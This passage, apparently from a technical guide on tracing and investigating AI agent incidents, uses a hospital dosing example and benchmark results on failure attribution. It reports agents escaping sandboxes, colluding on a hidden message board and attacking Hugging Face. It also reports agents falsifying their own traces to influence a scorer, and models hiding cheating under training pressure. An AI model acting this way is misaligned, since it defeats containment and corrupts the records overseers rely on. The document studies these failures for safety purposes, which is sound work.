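The hospital could also let the agents propose doses but have clinicians enter them. The agents would then need no credential for the pharmacy system, and engineers could confirm by inspection that they have none. A milder restriction would let the ordering agent make only small dose changes for low-risk drugs, and the pharmacy system would enforce those limits. The hazard would remain, but the worst accident would be less severe.

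Replacing the mitigation seems the best choice in this example. With the single-use credential, a lost approval number would stop the dose change instead of leaving an applied change that nobody can explain. The hospital could restrict the agents to proposals while it builds and tests the new gate. However, the old trial tested a different system, so its 2,824 linked changes are weak evidence about the new one. A rejected call can also delay a dose that a patient urgently needs, and that delay belongs in the hazard log as a separate hazard.

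### When to reopen a closed entry

An entry can also be reopened for reasons other than an incident. SMP11 calls for updating the hazard log when a change to the design, procedures or operating environment reveals a hazard, and when more information emerges about an existing one. AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk* adds changes to interfaces, users and missions, and data on the system's health. Both lists apply to language models and their logs with little adaptation, though neither mentions them.

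| Event | Example at the hospital | What the team should recheck |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | A patient receives a dose that no clinician approved | Whether the gate works at all |
| A change to an agent | A supplier replaces the planning agent's model or gives the ordering agent a new tool | Whether a new route to the pharmacy system exists |
| A change in use | The hospital extends the agents to the children's ward | Whether the severity and the dose limits still apply |
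| A change to access | An administrator creates an emergency account | Whether the proof about the gate still holds |
| A fault in the records | The daily comparison finds a dose change with no entry in the gate's log | Whether the approval exists elsewhere, and how long the fault has lasted |
| News about old evidence | A supplier reveals that its logs omitted refusals during the trial | Whether the trial still supports the closure |

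The last two are the easiest to miss because nothing has changed in the gate and no patient has been harmed, but they still count as further information about the hazard. The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log may have gone unrepaired for about a year, and any closure that relied on that log during that time would have warranted another review.

When an entry is reopened, it goes back to awaiting confirmation, and someone with authority decides whether the remaining controls are good enough for the agents to keep running in the meantime. To make that decision quickly, the team has to know which closures depended on the faulty log. Each closed entry should list the records used to close it, the component that wrote them and the versions in use at the time. The hospital should also save its own copy of those records with the entry, because the planning agent's supplier deletes its traces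 after 30 days, while under SMP11 the hazard log is kept for the whole life of the system.

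## How missing records weaken causal analysis after an incident

Suppose the hospital deploys its agents with the new gate, which issues a single-use credential for each approved dose. Dr Mensah asks the planning agent to review a dose of 20 mg and to go no higher than 40 mg until the patient has had a scan. The pharmacy system then sets the dose to 80 mg, with a valid credential from the gate. A clinic notices the error 35 days later, when the patient is already ill. By then the planning agent's supplier has deleted the trace, which it keeps for only 30 days.

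Once the hazard is reopened, an investigator would normally build a timeline, list possible causes, test each against the records, and then choose corrective actions.

### Building a timeline

The investigator begins by merging the surviving logs in order of time, but this can put events in the wrong order if the clocks disagree. If the gate's clock runs three minutes fast, an approval given at 14:05 appears in its log as 14:08, and a dose change that the pharmacy system logged at 14:06 seems to have come first. The approval number shows that the approval came first, because the pharmacy system could not have received the number before the gate issued it.

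The investigator should also mark gaps in the timeline. Between the entries for Dr Mensah's request and the approval, the investigator should write "no record of what the planning agent read" rather than assume it read what it usually reads.

Even a timeline without gaps does not establish what caused an incident. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. Investigators therefore have to infer which steps depended on which. Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. At the hospital, the investigator would want to know whether a scan result affected the dose and whether it was a good reason for that dose.

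### Listing the possible causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to analyze accidents after they happen. Like STPA, it models a system as controllers, commands and feedback. For each controller, investigators ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had.

Suppose Dr Lind approved the 80 mg dose. Under CAST, the investigator would then ask what Dr Lind could see when she approved it. If the gate's screen showed the dose but not Dr Mensah's limit, her approval was reasonable and retraining her would not fix the problem. For an agent, the equivalent information is the text its model received and the results its tools returned. Without records of these, the investigator can describe what the agent did but not explain why it did it.

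Uneven records can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. The gate's log, which contains Dr Lind's name, survived, but the planning agent's trace did not. An investigator who settles on the cause with the most evidence would probably blame her, even if the planning agent was at fault.

CAST covers people and organisations as well as software. For the agent itself, Ezell and colleagues provide a more specific list, with three kinds of factors:

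- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and the scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that it thinks as a person does.

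One incident can involve cognitive errors, system factors and contextual factors. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two. If malicious text on a web page makes an agent leak data, the page is a contextual factor and the scaffolding's failure to filter the text is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the organisation using the agent can block the page.

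System factors are often the hardest to establish. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together.

Ezell and colleagues match these factors to three kinds of information. Much of this information is private or commercially sensitive, so they distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers and the companies deploying agents should keep for investigators.

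| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators | Factors it helps test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components | All three |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings | Training details, a change log for each version, and a secure way to examine or run the system | Mainly system factors; access can help with all three |
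| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after | Contextual factors |

One proposal is to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation, or from the start where an incident would be more severe. Logs of medication doses would surely qualify for the longer period. But some developers offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they do not normally store inputs and outputs. A hospital might want such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy. It would then have to keep the logs itself, or accept that nobody could fully investigate a wrong dose.

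### Four possible causes of one wrong dose

If the new gate also lets a clinician amend a proposed dose before approving it, at least four different sequences of events could have produced the same line in the pharmacy system's log.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Record that separates it from the others | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text in the patient's record | A referral letter contained a hidden instruction to order 80 mg, and the planning agent followed it | The model's full input, with the source of each passage | Filter documents before agents read them |
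| Misread instruction | The model received the 40 mg limit and the correct scan status but proposed 80 mg anyway | Dr Mensah's request as the model received it, beside the model's output | Enforce the limit in ordinary software |
| Stale data from a tool | The scan tool returned last year's scan, so the limit seemed to have ended | The tool's response, including the date of the scan | Make the tool reject old results |
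| Mistaken approval | The planning agent proposed 40 mg, and Dr Lind changed it to 80 mg after confusing two patients | The gate's record of the dose proposed and the dose approved | Remove the option to amend doses |

The gate's record is the best place to start. If the planning agent proposed 40 mg, none of the first three causes can explain the 80 mg. If it proposed 80 mg, something went wrong before the proposal reached Dr Lind, though the investigator still has to ask why she approved it.

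Malicious text is easier to rule out as a cause than to confirm. If the model's input did not include the letter, the letter cannot have affected the proposal. Even if the letter was included, the agent might have ignored the hidden instruction and chosen 80 mg for another reason. The letter may remain in the patient's record long after the supplier deletes the trace, but only the trace would show whether the agent opened the letter.

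A misreading is difficult to establish because the investigator has to show that the model received the limit. The scaffolding might have dropped the limit when it shortened Dr Mensah's request. In that case, the fault would be a system factor and would need a different repair.

### What a lost record does to the probabilities

Suppose the gate's record shows that the planning agent proposed 80 mg, and the patient's record contains no hidden instructions. Two causes remain, stale data (S) and a misread limit (M), and the investigator considers them equally probable. The planning agent's reasoning text would help to decide between them. The investigator estimates that the phrase "scan complete" would appear in 90 percent of runs with stale data and in 10 percent of runs with a misread limit. If the text contains the phrase (E), Bayes' rule gives the new probability of stale data:

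P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | M) × P(M)]

= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Only the ratio matters. Any evidence nine times likelier under one of two equally probable causes raises that cause to 90 percent.

If the reasoning text is gone, the probability of stale data stays at 50 percent. The supplier would have deleted the text on schedule whichever cause was responsible, so its loss is equally likely under both and the likelihood ratio is one.

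A missing trace can be evidence when it is more likely under one cause than another. If an attack and a misreading were the only possible causes and equally likely at first, the probability of an attack would be 50 percent. If traces vanished in 30 percent of attacks but only 10 percent of misreadings, a missing trace would raise that probability to 75 percent. The hospital would need some basis for those figures, and routine deletion on day 30 does not provide one.

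If four possible causes of an incident are equally probable, a record that is nine times more likely under one cause than under each of the others raises that cause's probability from 25 to 75 percent. A second, independent record that favors the same cause equally strongly raises it to about 96 percent.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial cases like the tie between stale data and misreading. The two traces in each pair had different causes but looked identical once certain fields were hidden, so the only defensible answer was that the evidence did not identify the cause. Two of the five language models they tested named a cause every time, even when prompted to check the evidence first. That prompt reduced unsupported answers from the other three by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. A hospital that gives its incomplete logs to a language model may therefore get a specific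 cause that the logs cannot support.

### How often investigators find the cause when traces exist

Investigators still have to interpret the traces that survive. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels before they discussed them.

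The researchers then had GPT-4o analyze the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2 percent, compared with about 11.6 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

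The methods were more useful for finding patterns across failures than for explaining single incidents. Across one system's failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A hospital investigating 50 wrong doses might therefore learn which agent to examine first but still be unable to explain the dose that harmed a particular patient.

Results from October 2026 are sometimes better but still low. Several papers reran the step-by-step method as a baseline, using other language models. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the method found between 9 and 21 percent of decisive steps, depending on the model and the part of Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22 to 27 percent, or about 60 percent when an answer within three steps counts as correct. In *ReCast* (2026), the method found about 32 percent on automatically generated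 systems and 17 to 21 percent on the hand-built one.

TRAIL is another collection of agent traces in which people have marked the errors. Shah and Kathrotia report that language models designed for long texts performed poorly at locating these errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step in a trace can distort these scores, since a method can do well by guessing the usual position. It also cites studies that question whether a failure has one correct step.

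The hospital's case shows why. Suppose the planning agent misread the limit and Dr Lind, whose job was to catch such errors, approved the dose. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the misreading. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. It attributes the failure to the missed check if a later participant was responsible for checking and could still have corrected the mistake, which makes the approval the decisive step. A safety team would want to fix both problems, so it should not stop investigating once it has found the decisive step under either definition.

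TraceElephant is more informative about missing records. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full traces, then removed parts of the record to measure the effect. With the full traces, their main method identified the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. They also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, which contain only the agents' outputs.

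Zhu and Pu found a larger effect with synthetic faults. In their traces, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, and a later component acts on it correctly, so the visible error comes well after its cause. When they cut the traces down to basic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry format, the models still detected almost every failure but hardly ever found where it began. Accuracy fell to zero for every model when the trace omitted which reference the component had chosen.

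Shah and Kathrotia tested records of "state transfers", which show what content moved from a tool into the model's input, from there into a summary or memory, or from one agent to another. They inserted faults into 120 runs and compared these records with more ordinary logs.

| Test | Correct step with fuller records | Correct step with thinner records |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures | 30.3% | 17% |
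| Zhu and Pu, 216 synthetic faults | 33.8% to 97.2%, depending on the model | At most 0.5% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, 120 inserted faults | 98.3% | 10.8% to 16.7% |

The highest figures come from tests in which the researchers chose the faults, and Shah and Kathrotia also designed the records they were testing. TraceElephant is probably the better guide to what a hospital could expect, because its failures arose while agents attempted ordinary benchmark tasks. All three tests still point in the same direction, and missing inputs matter most for finding the exact step. When Shah and Kathrotia removed only the links showing where each piece of content came from, accuracy fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent.

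### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes only an agent's text survives, for example because someone pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Under implicit execution tracing, software shifts these scores slightly in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys later measures how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern. The auditor then looks for points where the best match changes and assigns each passage between those points to an agent.

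In the main tests, four to six agents worked together and the auditor saw only their combined text. The method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models dividing the text without a signature scored below 33 percent. The signature had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

Identifying which agent caused a failure was much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a language model to identify the responsible agent. With the signatures from implicit execution tracing, it succeeded in 21.51 to 24.45 percent of cases, depending on how it read the log, compared with 0 to 4.17 percent without them. The same three ways of reading the log had scored between 33 and 54 percent when the names were present, so the signatures only partly made up for the missing names.

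The method also has to be in place before the incident, every agent has to cooperate, and an auditor has to hold the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signature, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could remove or forge it. At the hospital, the method might show that the planning agent wrote a paragraph in the patient's notes. An order for "80 mg" is probably too short to carry a usable signature, and no signature could show what the agent had read or who approved the dose. Nian and colleagues, who cite these results in support of auditability, say that such recovery is no substitute for good logging.

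### When reasoning text does not give the cause

Even a complete trace may mislead, because reasoning text does not always match what produced an action. The calculation above assumed that "scan complete" was nine times as likely to appear with stale data as with a misread limit. If models often wrote the phrase for other reasons, it might appear in 60 percent of runs with stale data and 40 percent of runs with a misread limit. Finding it would then raise the probability of stale data only from 50 to 60 percent.

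Reasoning text is still worth keeping. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others (2025) in which OpenAI's models wrote out plans to cheat on tests before cheating. But Baker and others also found that penalising models for such text during training can lead them to hide the behaviour, so an innocent-looking trace is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

An investigator can use the model's reasoning text to suggest causes and then test them against records the model did not write. If the reasoning text contains "scan complete" but the scan tool returned "not yet done", stale data from that tool was not the cause. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the scaffolding, not the model, write the audit record.

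### When a rerun does not reproduce the action

The investigator could also rerun the planning agent, but it might propose 40 mg this time even with the original input. The supplier may also have updated the model, and the scan tool may now return the correct result.

Some causes of an agent's decision lie outside its input. Servers that run language models often store the results of processing earlier text to avoid repeating the work. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of agents that had abandoned a line of work and returned to an earlier point. In 25 of 63 cases, data left on the server from the abandoned work changed a decision, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Clearing and rebuilding the stored data fixed every case. An investigator with a perfect copy of the request could not have found this cause in it.

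Better records solve part of the problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies. Shah and Kathrotia would add an identifier for the stored data on the server, or a note that the supplier does not reveal it.

The investigator can also test whether the old scan could have caused the error without reproducing the original run exactly. In a copy of the system with no connection to the pharmacy, they could run the planning agent 100 times with last year's scan and 100 times with the correct scan status. If the agent proposed 80 mg in 72 of the first set and 8 of the second, this would show that the old scan can cause the error. The agent would also be nine times as likely to propose this dose with the old scan as with the correct status, which is the kind of ratio that Bayes' rule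 requires.

Rerunning the system from suspected steps has helped only modestly in the available tests. It raised the rate at which Chen and colleagues' method found the right step from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. A rerun also needs the original input. With the planning agent's trace deleted, the hospital would have to guess what input the model had received, and the rerun would show only what could have happened under that guess.

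### Choosing corrective actions when the cause is uncertain

The hospital's engineers could still check the current system by looking at whether any of 1,000 recent scan lookups returned an old result. Finding some would make stale data a more plausible explanation, though it would not show that the harmed patient's lookup returned an old result.

If stale data and a misread limit remain equally likely, repairing only the scan tool has an even chance of leaving the actual cause in place. A repair that addresses both would be better. The pharmacy system could store Dr Mensah's 40 mg limit in its own field and reject any higher dose until a clinician removes the limit. It would then block an 80 mg dose whether the error came from an agent's misreading, an old scan or a clinician's slip at the gate. However, clinicians would have to enter and remove the limits, and forgetting to remove one could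 delay a dose that a patient needs.

A dose limit guards against wrong doses from either cause, but the causes can still do other harm. For example, an old scan could lead the agent to cancel an appointment. The hazard log should therefore list both causes as unresolved and note the missing trace that would have shown which one was responsible. If the team records only the more convincing cause, nobody will have a reason to look for the other after the next wrong dose.

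## What investigators could reconstruct in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies had extensive records, but about a week passed before either knew that the two sets of records described the same incident.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began reaching the internet on July 8, found publicly exposed login credentials, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others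 ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What Hugging Face's logs showed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used the log to work out the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company also concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack through many thousands of actions spread across short-lived sandboxes.

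Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were or which language model they used. It did not even know whether this was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model that anyone can download. A command looks the same in a server's log whichever model wrote it.

Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage on the evidence behind it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. It reconstructed them from logs in an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them with its own platform's activity logs. The sandbox logs helped show what the agents had tried to do. The count includes only the actions that the company could recover, and it deciphered most, but not all, of the agents'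 encrypted material.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A hospital that expects to use a language model after an incident should check beforehand that the model will accept the material.

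### How the two investigations met

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but had not yet found evidence that it involved Hugging Face.

Responders found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account where the agents had kept material. When OpenAI reported this, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its investigation, along with the network name of an OpenAI server.

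These clues tied the attack to OpenAI's systems, but none of them identified an agent. Establishing which models and runs were involved required both the server name, which Hugging Face had, and OpenAI's own traces.

Chance also played a part, because the July 19 alert came from activity that, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to investigate, although Hugging Face could eventually have followed up the server name.

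### Alerts, containment and notification

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, software that supplied them with program packages. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

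Artifactory failed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then removed a credential that many research agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents built a new message board on July 8.

These events resemble a hazard closed too early. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its responders had found, but nobody had confirmed that supposedly isolated agents could no longer work together, which was the actual hazard. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see why the communication mattered. It also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. More logging would not have solved this problem, because the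 responders on June 27 already had the relevant facts.

In July, agents also behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Monitoring led to quick containment. OpenAI's monitoring had also worked on June 27, but its staff let the run continue. A hospital should therefore decide in advance which alerts stop an agent and who can overrule a stop.

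A company that knows about an incident can also be slow to tell the people affected. In the Australian Medicare portal case, the access took place on June 18, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after it happened. Because only the month of OpenAI's discovery is known, the delay before the discovery was between 44 and 74 days, and the delay between the discovery and the government learning of it was between 10 and 40 days.

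| Incident | Access | Delay until OpenAI knew | Further delay until the affected party knew of OpenAI's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | 9 days | None; OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |

Better monitoring might shorten the first delay. The second delay depends on what a company does with information it already has, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. Suppose a portal keeps access logs for 60 days. Entries from June 18 would expire on August 17. A warning on August 1 would give the portal's operator about two weeks to save them, but by September 10 they would be gone. The operator would then have to rely on the AI company's records of what the agent did. The Medicare dates alone don't show what the agent did in the portal or which records survived.

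### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and took part under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

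Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers had a copy of the board and about 1,300 traces, including the agents' reasoning text. They could follow messages back to the traces of the agents that wrote and read them, and so establish which agents had proposed an idea, which had taken it up and how the work had spread.

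The researchers' conclusions depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the traces. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could use these to study how attacking agents behaved, but not to estimate how many agents declined to join, because those agents were less likely to be included. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 traces, which overlapped with the first set and came from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers could then estimate that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack had quickly joined in. That figure does not apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never appeared on the board.

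The investigators also tested whether the traces were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the traces contained a little over 90 percent of it. Most traces had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting, and some ended early. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Like the comparison of the hospital's gate and pharmacy logs, this check cannot detect an action missing from both records.

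The traces also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing budget available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. They could follow the attack hour by hour, but they never learned why a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously early on July 12.

### Records that the agents had altered

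Many agents aimed to change their own traces, on the mistaken assumption that the test's automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of 1,300 traces, or 7.4 percent, in line with the "roughly 7%" in their summary. This is the share of traces with at least one false entry, not the share of all entries that were false.

The true share is probably higher, because the count came from an automated search that missed several cases the researchers found. Every falsification they saw was a small, obvious test, but obvious ones are the easiest to find. They doubted that the agents had done much worse, because they would then expect to see some cases in between, more ambitious than a test but not good enough to escape notice, and they found none. They still could not rule out that some tampering had left no sign.

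OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. It states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors use, yet the researchers found altered results in the traces OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record, but an investigator would then need that record too. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

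OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the computer cluster that ran it, so agents might have altered the messages before they were copied. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially changed. However, they had no traces from July 19. A copy taken on July 13 and stored where the agents could not reach it would have been better evidence for the week of the attack.

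The researchers also had far too much material to read, with many traces running to millions of tokens, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. This cost about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One agent initially left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent behind it had given it a deceptively innocent description.

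GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, though they caught no instance of this. Wijk described a more mundane problem in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, calling the AI analysis "very credulous" because the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed it. Hugging Face avoided using an implicated model only by luck, since it chose GLM-5.2 before it knew which models had attacked it.

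### What each set of evidence could establish

OpenAI's evidence was much better for explaining the agents' behaviour, but Hugging Face had more direct evidence of what happened on its own systems.

| Question | Hugging Face's platform and sandbox logs | OpenAI's traces and copy of the message board |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do at Hugging Face? | About 17,600 recovered actions, matched with the platform's own logs | The agents' commands and the results they received, with small gaps |
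| Whose agents were they? | A server name and a storage account, which pointed to OpenAI only after comparison | The model and the run, for the traces in the dataset |
| How did they work together? | Activity in the outside sandbox and on Hugging Face's systems | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Why did they do it? | Little direct evidence | Reasoning text and messages, which may not give the real cause |
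| Could the agents have altered the evidence? | Possibly, on machines they controlled | Yes; they falsified entries in at least 96 traces |

The agents' motive is still disputed, even with the fuller record. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the messages better, though it relies partly on reasoning text selected by credulous AI analysts.

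The best fix depends partly on what the agents wanted. Moving the solutions out of reach would remove much of the incentive if the agents were after solutions, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, they would still have a reason to attack anything that might reveal how it worked. Removing the impossible tasks would help in either case. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks drew agents to the board, and it does not depend on interpreting what the agents wrote about their motives.

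### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the period the investigators could study, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and planned repairs. The choice of the seven questions they answered was less one-sided, since six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

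Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects commercial secrecy as an excuse for restricted access. She argues that safety assessors can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the investigation's limits "terrifying".

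OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. Wijk and colleagues also praise the company for inviting them in early, answering questions and supplying more data on request. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company.

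The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigation. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The complaint about coverage is hard to answer, because six days on one part of a longer incident cannot establish how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems or whether the repairs will work. There is less reason to think OpenAI's terms distorted the findings about the attack itself. The published report differs from OpenAI's on the agents' motive and the altered records, which would be surprising if the company had controlled the report's conclusions. But outsiders cannot inspect the removed material, so they have to trust the investigators' statement that it was unimportant.

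Shortly before this investigation began, METR called for companies to log agent incidents systematically and submit the most serious to a deeper investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review closely (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It proposes much more access than its own staff received at OpenAI.

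| Access that METR proposes | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 traces, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
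| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes shorter ones to give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation fits the shorter form.

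OpenAI studied the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had increased during training, and that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious, though not more common. In some cases, training had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task. This is a plausible system factor, and OpenAI was well placed to find it. But the outside investigators could neither check the training records nor run the research model, so the account of how the behaviour arose depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

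Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic US representative, wants to make incident reports mandatory. He told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such events voluntarily. A reporting deadline could shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case. But it would not give investigators access to a model or its training records, or recover logs that an affected organisation deleted before the report arrived.

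## Traceability requirements for agents and how to test them

OpenAI's investigators lacked exact times for most of the agents' actions, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Preventing these gaps would have been easier than filling them in later, but it requires deciding beforehand what agents must record and then checking that they record it.

A traceability requirement specifies what a system must record, protect and keep so that people can reconstruct its actions, and it must be testable. "Log all agent activity comprehensively" is not testable, because a supplier and a customer could examine the same log and disagree about whether it complied. The last of OWASP's four threat-modeling questions is whether the team did a good enough job, but OWASP's advice on untraceable actions (entry T8) includes no test that would answer that question for a log.

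### Deriving a requirement from a threat

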